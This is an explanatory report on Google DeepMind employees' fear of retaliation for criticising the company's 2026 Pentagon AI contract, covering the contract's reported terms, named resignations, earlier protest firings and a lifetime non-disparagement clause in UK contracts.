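# Fear of career retaliation among Google DeepMind staff who object to military AI work

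## The Pentagon contract and the staff who left over it

In October 2026 British and Israeli news outlets reported that Google DeepMind employees feared that criticising the company's work for the US military would harm their careers. In November the dispute spread to a clause in the company's UK employment contracts that forbids criticism of Google for life. Both disputes stem from a contract that Google signed in April 2026 with the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), and from a 2018 promise about weapons that Google withdrew in 2025.

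Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, is based in London and builds Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose AI models. It began as an independent company, DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) recounts that the sale came with an explicit promise to keep the company's AI out of military and weapons work. Alex Turner was a research scientist at the laboratory until he resigned over the Pentagon contract, so he is one of the people this section describes as well as a source for it. Demis Hassabis, one of the founders, ran the laboratory until 5 August 2026, when he became chairman and left the chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, in charge (Fortune, *The end of an era at Google DeepMind*, 2026).

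### The promise of 2018 and its removal

Google's first major dispute with its staff over military work concerned Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage to help choose targets. Thousands of employees protested in 2018, several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, describes how the company then published rules for its AI work, called the AI Principles. A section titled "Applications we will not pursue" ruled out weapons whose main purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Turner credits the rules with Google's decision that same year to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract.

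Also in 2018, Hassabis, his co-founder Shane Legg, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean and DeepMind as an organisation signed a public pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Google as a whole did not sign. Much of the later anger at DeepMind's leaders stems from the pledge.

On 4 February 2025 Hassabis co-authored a post announcing a new version of the AI Principles, which no longer included the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance. Google now committed to assessing each case and proceeding where the benefits substantially outweighed the harms, with human oversight, testing, and respect for international law and human rights. In the update, Google also cited global competition in AI and called on companies and governments to work together on national security, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put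 Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

Hassabis has since insisted that the principles "haven't changed". Turner finds this impossible to reconcile with the deleted section. He argues that a company commits itself in advance so that it can't talk itself out of the commitment later, when the benefits look large, and that a rule to weigh benefits against harms doesn't prevent this. The change also weakened the position of employees who object to weapons contracts. Before February 2025, they could ask whether a contract broke a published rule. Afterwards, they were mostly disagreeing with management's judgement.

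A second contract runs through the dispute. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a deal worth about $1.2 billion to supply cloud computing to Israel. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, describes it as giving Israel's military and its leading arms makers a set of advanced AI tools. When employees protested against Nimbus in 2024, Google fired more than two dozen of them, a case that Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* treats as a sign of how far the company had moved since Maven. (The Israeli news site Ynet has dated the contract itself to 2024. That is the year of the firings; The Intercept was already covering Nimbus in July 2022.)

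### What Google agreed to in April 2026

Google had contracted with the Pentagon after Maven and before the April agreement. In July 2025, a vice president at Google's public-sector arm announced a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon's AI office (Kelly, 2025). By the following spring, the Pentagon had made Gemini available to three million of its personnel on unclassified systems. In 2026, Google moved into classified work, and the Pentagon wanted different terms for it.

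On 9 January the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts for "any lawful use". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted to keep its contract's exceptions for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It refused the new terms in February, and the government labelled it a "supply chain risk", a designation previously used only for foreign companies. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI accepted. Google signed at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). That same day, more than 600 employees had asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse. Google did not tell its staff it had signed, and they found out from news stories shared in group chats.

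The contract allows the Pentagon to use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". It states that Google's AI is not meant for mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons, including target selection, and "should not be used for" either purpose "without appropriate human oversight and control". The contract gives Google no "right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", and it requires Google to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

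This wording became public through The Information, a technology news site. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* cautioned at the time that the central phrase rested on a single anonymous source and that Google had never confirmed the specific terms of its Pentagon work. The phrase now has more support. A Pentagon official confirmed the "lawful use" language to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), and a source confirmed it separately for Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google confirmed that it had amended its Pentagon contract, and its public statements closely match the sentence on surveillance and weapons, including the word "should". The veto clause and the duty to adjust filters still depend mainly on The Information's account.

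Lawyers who have looked at the reported wording think the sentence on weapons and surveillance restricts the Pentagon very little. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, points out that contracts create duties with "shall not" or "will not". In his reading, "'Should not' imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon", so the military could use Gemini for either purpose without breaching the contract. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* relays a second objection from Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, that "appropriate human oversight" need not mean that a person is involved between the identification of a target and the order to fire. The BBC has described the same sentence as a limit on the two uses. It may be a political limit, but it's hard to see how Google could enforce it.

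That leaves "lawful" as the only limit, and here the argument is more about American law than about the contract. Legal experts told Nolan that US authorities can currently buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI legally, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance of Americans. Autonomous targeting can also be lawful in some circumstances. In a February message to colleagues, Turner noted that the department had itself declared its attacks on boats off Venezuela legal, attacks that had by then killed more than 150 people. Without a veto, Google would have to accept such a judgement even if its own lawyers disagreed.

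A supplier can also enforce limits through the filters and trained refusals that block some requests to commercial AI models. Bullock reads the clause on safety filters as requiring Google to remove any safeguard that blocks a lawful purpose, whereas OpenAI says it kept full discretion over its safeguards. Mainly because of this difference, several experts regard Google's terms as the most permissive of the published deals. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called them "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. The comparison is tentative because OpenAI has released only a small part of its contract, and Bullock warned that other passages might undercut the assurances in it.

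Google may also be unable to see what the military does with the models. On 1 May the War Department announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". Its release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, which the Pentagon added later that day (Breaking Defense, 2026). The networks carry the department's security grades Impact Level 6 and 7. Turner argues that such systems must stay isolated from commercial clouds, and he guesses that Google installs servers inside the military's own cluster and then cannot see the requests they handle. His guess fits the purpose of a classified network. If he is right, Google could not tell whether anyone had ignored the "should not" sentence.

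An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan that models like Gemini are currently too large and too slow to run inside a drone. But he worried that once companies had handed over general-purpose AI on these terms, they would find it much harder to tighten the terms for later, more capable systems.

### Google's case for the work

Defending the contract, a Google spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the company supports government agencies in "areas like logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation, fleet maintenance" and in protecting critical infrastructure. The spokesperson called access to Google's commercial models on industry-standard terms "a responsible approach to supporting national security", and repeated that nobody should use AI for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States unless humans oversee it appropriately. *Google Defends Pentagon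 AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reported that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended the agreement the day after it was signed. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. In October it told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable-use policies and its AI Principles, and that employees have channels for raising concerns.

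The list of peaceful uses, such as translation and fleet maintenance, probably describes much of the work accurately, but the contract permits any lawful purpose. The claim about review is stronger than critics sometimes allow. Bloomberg reported in April that Google had quietly withdrawn from a Pentagon competition to develop drone swarms, and Turner, who has little patience with the company's leaders, took this as a sign that its ethics review sometimes has a real effect. But he argues that reviewers can only weigh uses they know about, and a general licence for classified work, unlike a bid for a drone project, does not specify its purpose.

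Hassabis has also made a geopolitical argument, close to the reasoning in the 2025 post, that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values prevail. Turner accepts this for the sake of argument but replies that a company could supply the military and still refuse particular uses. It is less clear whether a company could do so in the spring of 2026. Anthropic had tried, and the Pentagon had ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. By May, Google could say that its competitors had accepted similar terms and that refusal carried serious legal and business risks. Pentagon officials say they have no wish to conduct mass domestic surveillance or build fully autonomous weapons, but they will not give a private company the final say over how the military uses its tools. That position may be reasonable for an elected government, but Google may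 still have conceded more than it had to, since OpenAI appears to have kept control of its filters.

### Who left, and why

Four people have resigned under their own names and given military work as a reason.

- June 2026: René Mayrhofer, a Google director responsible for the security of the Android platform. He said that management had lost its moral compass and that his decision had become "unavoidable". Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reported the resignation on 12 June.
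- July 2026: Alex Turner, research scientist at Google DeepMind. Turner published his essay on 15 July and wrote that he could no longer work for Google in good conscience once it had signed without binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.
- October 2026: Andreas Kirsch, research scientist at Google DeepMind. He told the BBC that Google's governance and oversight were not sufficient for the responsible use of AI in military and classified settings.
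- 20 October 2026: Sofia Liguori, research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, on her last day after three years. She objected to helping build technology that "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war".

Three of the four worked at DeepMind, while Mayrhofer worked elsewhere in Google. The contract was not the only reason some of them left. Turner began his campaign in January over Google's sales of cloud services to US immigration agencies, and broadened it when the Pentagon began to press AI companies. Liguori started to doubt her employer when she learned about Nimbus. She stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday, and by the time she resigned she had come to think that the race to deploy AI agents was itself a "net evil".

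Few departures beyond these four are documented. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes a BBC report based on conversations with "several tech workers" who had recently resigned from the laboratory or were leaving. The BBC gave no total, as EconoTimes points out, and its several workers may include Kirsch and Liguori. Turner, who had spent months organising among his colleagues, knew in July of only one other person who had left over the deal. In August, three current employees and one former employee told Fortune about a bruising internal fight over defence contracts, but they also blamed low morale on delayed models and the loss of prominent colleagues. The contract certainly led some staff to leave, but nobody outside the company can say how many.

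Several of the best-known departures of 2026 should not be counted as resignations over the contract. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, left for OpenAI in June. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, left for Anthropic the same week. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) attributed both moves to competition for talent. Jeff Dean's exit, announced on 5 August, is harder to classify because he had signed the 2018 pledge and publicly backed Anthropic in court against the Pentagon. Turner welcomed it as Dean honouring his pledge, but acknowledged that no public information connects the departure to the contract.

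## What staff feared and what grounds they had

The people who resigned could speak because they were leaving. The reports of October 2026 also described colleagues who stayed at Google DeepMind and kept quiet, apparently because they thought criticising the company's military work would damage their careers. They had some grounds for thinking so. Google fired about 50 employees after a protest in 2024, and in 2025 it dismissed a DeepMind engineer who had campaigned against its services to Israel's military. But several employees publicly attacked the Pentagon contract under their own names and kept their jobs until they chose to leave.

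### Retaliation, fear and discouragement

Retaliation is harm that an employer does to a worker because the worker objected to something or reported it. An engineer who criticises a contract and then misses a promotion has suffered retaliation only if the criticism was a reason for the decision, and managers who punish critics seldom write that down. The legal tests are narrower than this definition and don't cover many objections to lawful company decisions.

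A chilling effect occurs when people stay silent because they expect harm, even if nobody has punished anyone. If ten researchers delete a draft message because they remember that a colleague lost his job, the effect is real even if he lost it for theft. Fear does not always silence people. Sofia Liguori, the research engineer who left in October, worried that Google would sue her but gave interviews anyway.

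A manager can also discourage criticism without changing the critic's pay, rank or job, for example by asking an engineer to drop a subject or by deleting posts from an internal forum, as happened to Liguori's posts. The critic loses an audience, and colleagues may take this as a warning and go quiet. If the company later dismisses someone for ignoring the warning, the discouragement becomes part of a retaliation case.

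The October testimony is evidence of fear, but it isn't enough by itself to show that Google harmed anyone. That requires evidence of what happened to particular people.

### The October testimony

The Israeli report is *גוגל מעמיקה את הקשרים עם הצבא, וחוקרי ה-AI שלה עוזבים במחאה* (וולמן, 2026), a Hebrew article by Israel Wolman that the news site Ynet published on 22 October. According to its subheading, employees were afraid that voicing criticism would harm their careers. In the text, Wolman cites a BBC report from a few days earlier for the claim that many employees were afraid to talk about their concerns because their contracts forbade them to criticise the company in public. The British and Israeli reports therefore rest on the same interviews and should be counted as one source.

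The subheading and the sentence credited to the BBC also describe slightly different fears. Someone worried about a contract term fears breaking it, which could lead to dismissal or a lawsuit. Harm to a career is broader and might include a missed promotion or a dull assignment. Ynet may have taken the phrase about career harm from the BBC or used it as loose shorthand for the contract.

EconoTimes also retold the BBC's report, two days after Ynet. It named Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, the research scientist who had resigned earlier that month, but it did not mention fear. Neither outlet attributes the claim that colleagues were afraid to Liguori, Kirsch or any other named person. It is also unclear whether "many" means that most of the people the BBC interviewed felt afraid, or that a few of them believed many of their colleagues did.

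Ynet reports that current and former employees questioned how much human oversight the military would apply at critical moments, and whether anyone could verify it. They also thought that today's AI models were not safe enough for military use. These judgements are as much technical as moral, and the people best placed to make them are at the laboratory.

Other reporters had found similar reluctance. In May, the DeepMind researcher who discussed the contract with Nolan asked for anonymity to speak freely about the company. In November, the Washington Post interviewed staff in London about the contract clause. InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026), a summary taken from another Ukrainian site, relays one anonymous employee's view that management simply wanted to intimidate its developers. Two others told the Post about a group where dozens of staff had discussed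 the consequences of signing the clause. Some compared it to the surveillance state in George Orwell's *1984*.

The Post's interviews are separate from the BBC's, though the same people may have spoken to both. They also cover a different subject, since the staff in InternetUA's summary wanted to tell the public about the risks of AI in general and did not mention the Pentagon. Anonymity is only weak evidence of fear, because an employee whose contract forbids public criticism has a reason to withhold their name even if they think punishment is unlikely. Still, three news organisations found DeepMind staff who were reluctant to criticise openly, and it seems safe to conclude that some were afraid.

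The fear is also older than the Pentagon contract. In October 2021, more than 90 Google workers and 300 Amazon workers signed a letter against Project Nimbus, the cloud contract with Israel. Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel* reports that all of them signed anonymously "because we fear retaliation". The letter came two and a half years before the mass firings of 2024, so those firings can't have created the fear, although they may well have deepened it.

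### The harms staff had in mind

Dismissal is the easiest harm for outsiders to see, and some critics had come to terms with it. Liguori told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that she had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but that the risk of "being sued by Google is different". Google's parent company, Alphabet, was valued at around $3.5 trillion, and her contract barred her for life from criticising Google. In the first week of November, a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. That removed much of the basis for Liguori's fear. As Breese reports it, the promise covers people who have left, so it does less for current staff.

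A stalled career is much harder to detect. The best-documented allegation comes from a New York lawsuit, Skaf v. Google. Reason's *Retaliation Lawsuit Against Google by Ex-Employee Who Engaged in Anti-Israel Protests* (2026) reprints part of the judge's summary of it. Skaf, who joined Google in January 2009, complained to its Employee Relations department in March 2024 about harassment that she said she had suffered as an Arab woman and a critic of Nimbus. Google had been discussing a transfer that would have improved her chances of promotion, and she alleges that it dropped the discussion immediately after her complaint. If she is right, Google retaliated against her, and almost nobody outside the company would have known if she had not sued. However, the alleged trigger was her harassment complaint, not her criticism of Nimbus.

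Skaf's case also bears on the fear of being watched. In 2021 she asked whether Nimbus complied with Google's AI Principles, and she says the company "informally flagged" her without an official reprimand. It is unclear what the flag involved or whether it affected her later. In March 2024 the Daily Wire, a conservative American news site, published her name, work location and internal profile picture, along with screenshots of her posts from Google's messaging systems. Somebody with access to those systems presumably passed them on. An employee thinking of posting on an internal forum might reasonably worry about colleagues as well as managers.

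Alex Turner, the research scientist who campaigned against the Pentagon contract before resigning over it, writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that he understood Google to disapprove of staff who organised directly in large internal channels. So he posted his arguments in a discussion channel, noted who responded with a heart, and approached those people privately about a petition.

Evidence is thinnest on whether objecting makes it harder to get hired elsewhere. Few companies build frontier AI models, and most of the large ones have accepted military terms similar to Google's, so a known objector might expect them to be reluctant to hire. Turner's experience suggests otherwise, since he declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed by choice when he published his essay. But he was an established researcher in a field where laboratories compete for staff, and a junior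 engineer could not count on the same interest.

Some of the anxiety came from general job insecurity and had little to do with protest. Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Project Maven in 2018, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry had weakened employees' position and made it harder to organise. She said companies wanted to move money into AI and thought it might even replace engineers. An employee who already fears redundancy has more to lose by annoying a manager, even one who has never punished a critic.

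### How Google treated earlier protesters

The successful 2018 revolt against Project Maven gives the fear the least support. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that about 4,000 employees signed a petition, and neither it nor Fortune reports that Google fired anyone for the protest. But Laura Nolan says management learned a lesson from the revolt and began to crack down on internal communication, closing many internal mailing lists and the company's internal social network.

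These closures affected everybody, so they were not retaliation against particular critics, but they may have contributed to a chilling effect. An employee runs little risk by adding her name when she can see that 4,000 colleagues agree with her, but she may assume that she is alone if she can't find out what her colleagues think.

A second protest that year led to accusations of retaliation. On 1 November 2018 some 20,000 employees walked out over Google's handling of sexual harassment. The following April two of the organisers, Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, told colleagues that Google was punishing them for organising the walkout. Stapleton said her manager had told her she would lose half her team, and Whittaker said she would have to give up her outside work on AI ethics to keep her job. Google denied retaliating and said it regularly reorganised teams and changed assignments.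 Both women left within a few months, and no court ruled on their claims. The dispute is hard to resolve because retaliation depends on motive, and the two sides disagreed about the motive for changes that companies make all the time.

The dismissals of 2019 were more clear-cut. In November Google fired four employees who had been organising colleagues, partly against the company's work for US border authorities. Google said they had broken its data-security rules by searching for and sharing other people's documents. In December it fired a fifth, Kathryn Spiers, a security engineer who had written a browser notification telling colleagues about their right to organise. Google said she had misused her access to a security tool. A year later the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces that right, issued a complaint accusing Google of illegally spying on workers and illegally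 firing two of the five, Spiers and Laurence Berland. The complaint was not a judgment, but it meant that the board had examined Google's stated reasons and did not accept them for those two dismissals.

AI researchers may remember Timnit Gebru's departure in December 2020 better than the others because it involved research. Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team and had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, later wrote that the paper did not meet the company's bar for publication. Gebru set out conditions for staying, and Google replied that it accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her. Even on Google's account, a well-known researcher lost her job within days of a dispute over a paper about a technology Google was developing.

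The Nimbus protests of 2024 led to by far the largest number of dismissals. On 16 April employees staged sit-ins at Google offices in New York, Sunnyvale and Seattle, demanding that the company cancel the contract and deal with the harassment of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim staff. According to Skaf's complaint, the New York group sat on the tenth floor, handed out leaflets and gave speeches. Her employment ended the next day. Google fired 28 people and soon afterwards about 20 more, and said all of them had taken part in disruptive activity inside its buildings.

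At least one engineer whom Google fired over a protest denies taking part. Mezha.Media's *Google fires software engineer over protest he says he didn't participate in* (2024) reports his claim that he only went to look. By his account, he returned at about five in the afternoon, remarked that the protesters were still there, and finished his working day on a nearby sofa. Google dismissed him by email the next evening, and he says nobody from human resources had asked him whether he took part. Google says it had confirmed each person's involvement. If the engineer is telling the truth, an employee could lose a job merely by being seen near a protest, and the incident would frighten people who had no intention of joining one.

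*Google fired a software engineer over an anti-war demonstration* (Del Valle, 2024) reported that on 30 April 2024 more than 50 other employees filed a complaint with the labour board, alleging unlawful retaliation and asking for their jobs back. Some also went to court. *Google Must Defend Pro-Palestinian Workers’ Retaliation Claim* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported that in September 2025 Judge Beth Labson Freeman, in California, let a group of former employees continue with a federal retaliation claim but dismissed their state-law claims. In July 2026 Judge Jesse Furman, in New York, allowed part of Skaf's suit to go forward.

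The workers have not won either case. At this stage a judge decides only whether the alleged conduct, if it happened, could be illegal, and Freeman wrote that the federal claim needed more factual development. The California claim also depends on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which concerns discrimination. The workers argue that they were protesting against both the contract and the treatment of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim colleagues. Someone who objected only to the Pentagon contract would find it harder to use that argument.

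### The dismissal at DeepMind

Most of the people Google fired in 2024 worked in the United States and had occupied an office. A closer precedent for DeepMind's London staff is the case of a DeepMind AI research engineer whom Google dismissed in autumn 2025. He has not made his name public and is now bringing a claim in an English employment tribunal. Foxglove, a campaigning legal organisation that supports him, gives his side of the case in its press release *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026). Computer Weekly obtained Google's response.

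The engineer used discussion forums, email and flyers to question Google's services to Israel's military. After Google dropped its pledge against weapons and surveillance in February 2025, he also helped organise a petition to restore it, which several hundred colleagues signed. Human resources staff then called him to meetings. According to Foxglove, these gave him "the strong impression" that Google actively discouraged any communication that criticised the change to the AI Principles or linked Google UK to the war in Gaza. Afterwards he distributed more flyers and posters, and Google dismissed him. Foxglove dates the dismissal to October 2025 and Computer Weekly to September.

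He claims that he was unfairly dismissed, discriminated against for believing that nobody should be complicit in war crimes, and punished for whistleblowing. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Computer Weekly that his account "does not accurately reflect the facts" and that Google would not dismiss an employee for sharing opinions or engaging in constructive debate in line with its policies. Google has not publicly said why it dismissed him, and no ruling was publicly known by early December 2026.

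Google's assurance depends heavily on the phrase about policies. The company writes those policies and can decide that a subject falls outside them. Skaf's complaint gives an example from the United States. On 12 October 2023, five days after the Hamas attack on Israel, Google's moderators advised employees to avoid discussing events in Israel and Palestine and to limit related posts to support for colleagues. That December, Skaf reported an internal message stating that "Israel will prevail". The moderators left it up, apparently because it predated the guidance. When she then posted a Palestinian flag with the words "Palestine will prevail", they removed the post and temporarily banned her from the platform.

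Each step in that sequence may have a defensible reason. Employers often restrict political argument at work, and a rule has to start on some date. But an engineer can't tell from Google's assurance whether criticising a military contract will count as constructive debate, and cautious people will assume that it won't.

The tribunal case is the most relevant piece of evidence about the risk at DeepMind, because the engineer worked there and objected to military uses of its technology in ways much milder than occupying a building. If the tribunal finds that Google dismissed him for his views, staff's fear in 2026 will look well founded. If it finds that he ignored reasonable instructions about flyers and posters, his colleagues will still have learned that they can lose their jobs for persisting, but staff who write one critical message would have less reason to worry.

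### Critics who kept their jobs

Turner campaigned openly. On 26 February 2026 he called on Google, in DeepMind's current-events channel, to stand with Anthropic against the Pentagon, and more than 125 colleagues responded with hearts. He emailed the chief executives of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, and organised a petition to Jeff Dean that about 250 people signed within a day or two. When Google signed the contract, he called its terms "Shameful" on X, while still an employee. His long account of the campaign mentions no discipline. Before sending Demis Hassabis a direct message in April, he thought the worst realistic outcome was that Hassabis might tell him to go through his manager next time.

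That is a striking estimate from someone who was deliberately pestering executives. Turner admits he got scared during the campaign, and he took precautions. He did not talk to journalists about it while he was campaigning, even off the record, because, he says, he wanted to change the company from inside. He also wrote his proposal for contract safeguards in his own time, using holiday. His caution also left Google with fewer grounds for disciplining him.

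Andreas Kirsch also criticised the contract under his own name while he worked at DeepMind. eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* (2026) reports that he said he was "ashamed" of the decision. By July he had also published an essay, *Trust is not Governance*, which Turner cites as reaching the same conclusion he did about the value of a leader's seat at the table. Kirsch stayed at DeepMind until he resigned in October, more than five months after the contract, and no report has surfaced that Google disciplined him.

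Others were also open about their views. While still employed, Liguori told Bloomberg that the company had responded to workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust its leaders, and that "it's all left very broad". According to IBTimes UK, 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents openly signed the April letter asking Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work. René Mayrhofer, the Android security director, accused management of deciding such matters without debate. eWeek reported that he would still serve out his notice, until 31 August. In March, Dean and 17 others from DeepMind had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner reports that Pichai tried to persuade Dean to stay when Dean left in August.

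There is no publicly known case of Google punishing someone for criticising the Pentagon contract. The known dismissals over military work all concern Israel, and all followed physical protest or the distribution of flyers and posters on top of written criticism. Google may have become more tolerant since 2024, or it may treat a post on X differently from a sit-in. It may also have judged that firing a prominent AI researcher over weapons would attract more attention than the researcher's posts.

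### Estimating the risk

The critics who apparently escaped punishment are too few to show that the fear was exaggerated. Even if Google punished none of the four who resigned under their own names (Turner, Kirsch, Liguori and Mayrhofer) for speaking, their experience can't rule out a risk of one in two by the usual statistical standard. If each had independently faced a 53% risk of punishment, all four would still have escaped about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). If all 20 of the senior staff who signed the April letter escaped as well, that group alone would still be compatible with a risk of about 14%. Even these figures are too reassuring because they assume independence, and executives could have decided how to treat all the critics at once.

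These people were also not typical. Turner was prepared to quit, Mayrhofer had already resigned when his criticism reached the press, and directors and vice presidents have more protection than junior engineers. Turner's strategy relied on his judgment that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers left but would care a great deal about losing a few people it could not easily replace. If he was right, the company had the most reason to tolerate the publicly known critics. The people who felt most exposed would have kept quiet, so they don't appear in the count.

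Some punishments would also go unnoticed. Journalists hear about dismissals, especially 50 at once, but rarely about a poor performance rating or a transfer that never happens. Even the employee may not know the reason for these.

A person who judges the danger from headlines will overestimate it, because dissent that goes unpunished seldom makes the news. The 2024 firings followed the occupation of offices, so they are a poor guide to what happens to someone who signs a letter. Thousands of employees signed the Maven petition. The 2026 letter had around a thousand signatures by early May, according to the researcher who spoke to Nolan. No reports have emerged that Google fired anyone for signing. Many of DeepMind's London employees also have a legal right not to be unfairly dismissed, whereas American employers can usually dismiss staff without giving a reason.

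Silence is also an unreliable measure of fear. Some employees presumably agreed with the contract, and Nolan's researcher said in May that many staff still didn't know about it. People outside Google stayed silent too. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Turner asked prominent AI scientists who didn't work there, including Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, to make public statements. By his account, Russell agreed to try but issued no statement, and Bengio's office declined. Turner thinks fear of the Trump administration partly explains why neither these outsiders nor Google's senior staff spoke out. If so, some DeepMind staff would have stayed silent even if Google had welcomed criticism.

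A worker can also have good reason to stay quiet when the risk of retaliation is low. Someone who thinks that signing a letter has a 1% chance of damaging a well-paid career, and no chance of changing the contract, has more to lose than to gain by signing. By the spring of 2026, many employees had grounds to think that signing would not change the contract. Google had ignored petitions before, and the contract was already in force when most of them learned of it. A modest fear could therefore have kept many employees quiet even if there were no new punishments.

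Google has records that would allow a better estimate, but it has not published them. They show how many employees it has disciplined after they criticised military work, what each of them did, and how the careers of open critics have compared with those of similar colleagues who said nothing.

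## The contract clause that bars criticism for life

Some of Google DeepMind's UK employment contracts contain a non-disparagement clause, which forbids employees from criticising Google, even when they use only public information. News reports often confuse it with a confidentiality clause, which forbids employees from revealing the company's secrets, whether or not they are criticising it.

After resigning, Sofia Liguori told an interviewer that she was "so disgusted by Google" (Ette Media, *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'*, 2026). The remark disparages the company but reveals nothing confidential, so it could breach only a non-disparagement clause. An engineer who admiringly told a friend at another laboratory how Google trained an unreleased Gemini model would breach a confidentiality clause without criticising anyone.

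Much of the November coverage missed this difference. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* calls the clause an NDA, or non-disclosure agreement, which is a promise of confidentiality. The Brazilian outlet Jornal 24 Horas' *Funcionários do Google querem ‘revelar a verdade sobre a IA’* (2026) also refers to confidentiality agreements.

The mix-up makes the staff's demand look larger than it is. One DeepMind employee told the Washington Post that the public deserved to know about the technology's harms, and that people often learned of them only when someone spoke out. Even if Google deleted every non-disparagement clause, that employee still could not publish unreleased test results, but she could say that Google had released a model too early if she could make the case from public information.

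A warning about AI in general probably doesn't breach the clause, because it criticises no particular company. Jornal 24 Horas notes that the head of DeepMind warned in October of serious incidents involving AI agents. A researcher who names the product or decision that worries her may breach the clause, but a warning that names neither is much less useful.

### What is known of the wording

Nobody has published the text of the clause. The Post reviewed one employment contract and interviewed two current employees, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). The reports agree that the clause bars criticism of Google and continues indefinitely after the employee leaves. Liguori told the BBC that in principle she could not criticise the company for the rest of her life.

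*Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that many staff signed the clause as a condition of employment. Because the ban lasts for life, they promised silence about decisions they could not foresee. Liguori joined in May 2023, when Google's AI Principles still ruled out weapons. If the clause was in her contract from the start, she agreed never to criticise a company that was publicly promising not to do the work she later resigned over.

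Google has not disclosed how many people the clause covers. International Business Times refers to "some" London employees, and Jornal 24 Horas says that many of those who checked their contracts found the same restriction. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that DeepMind has about 1,200 employees in London, which is a rough ceiling for current staff there. Former employees would add to that number, but nobody has estimated by how much.

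It is also unclear when Google introduced the clause, whether UK staff outside DeepMind have it, and whether it exempts people who report wrongdoing. There are no known reports of Google suing anyone for breaking it.

The definition of disparagement matters most. A clause that covered only statements the speaker knew to be false would not restrict honest critics. One that covered any statement likely to harm Google's reputation could, read literally, bar a former employee from writing that Gemini had given her a wrong answer. Staff who have read their contracts know which definition is closer to theirs, but outsiders can't tell from the published accounts.

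### How the clause became public

In October Liguori told the BBC that she had decided to ignore the clause. Her criticism went much further than her comment to Bloomberg in the spring.

On 21 October Andreas Kirsch congratulated her on X and added that staff were scared to speak about AI safety and military uses because their contracts prohibited public criticism. Kirsch had just left DeepMind, so he was in a position to know. But he linked to a news story and may have been repeating its wording, so his post is better read as an insider's endorsement of the October reports than as separate testimony.

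Liguori's former colleagues then checked their own contracts, and dozens joined a discussion of the clause on an internal platform. Most accounts attribute this to Liguori's interview, while International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) attributes it to both October resignations. Since so many people had to check, they seem to have signed the clause without paying it much attention, or to have forgotten it. For these employees, at least, the clause can't have been the main reason they stayed silent before October.

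The Post reported the protest on 3 November. The two employees it interviewed asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation, even though dozens of their colleagues had been complaining on a platform that Google runs. Staff evidently thought it riskier to talk to a newspaper than to criticise the company in front of each other, as one would expect if the clause mattered to them. They wanted Google to remove the clause from the contracts they had already signed.

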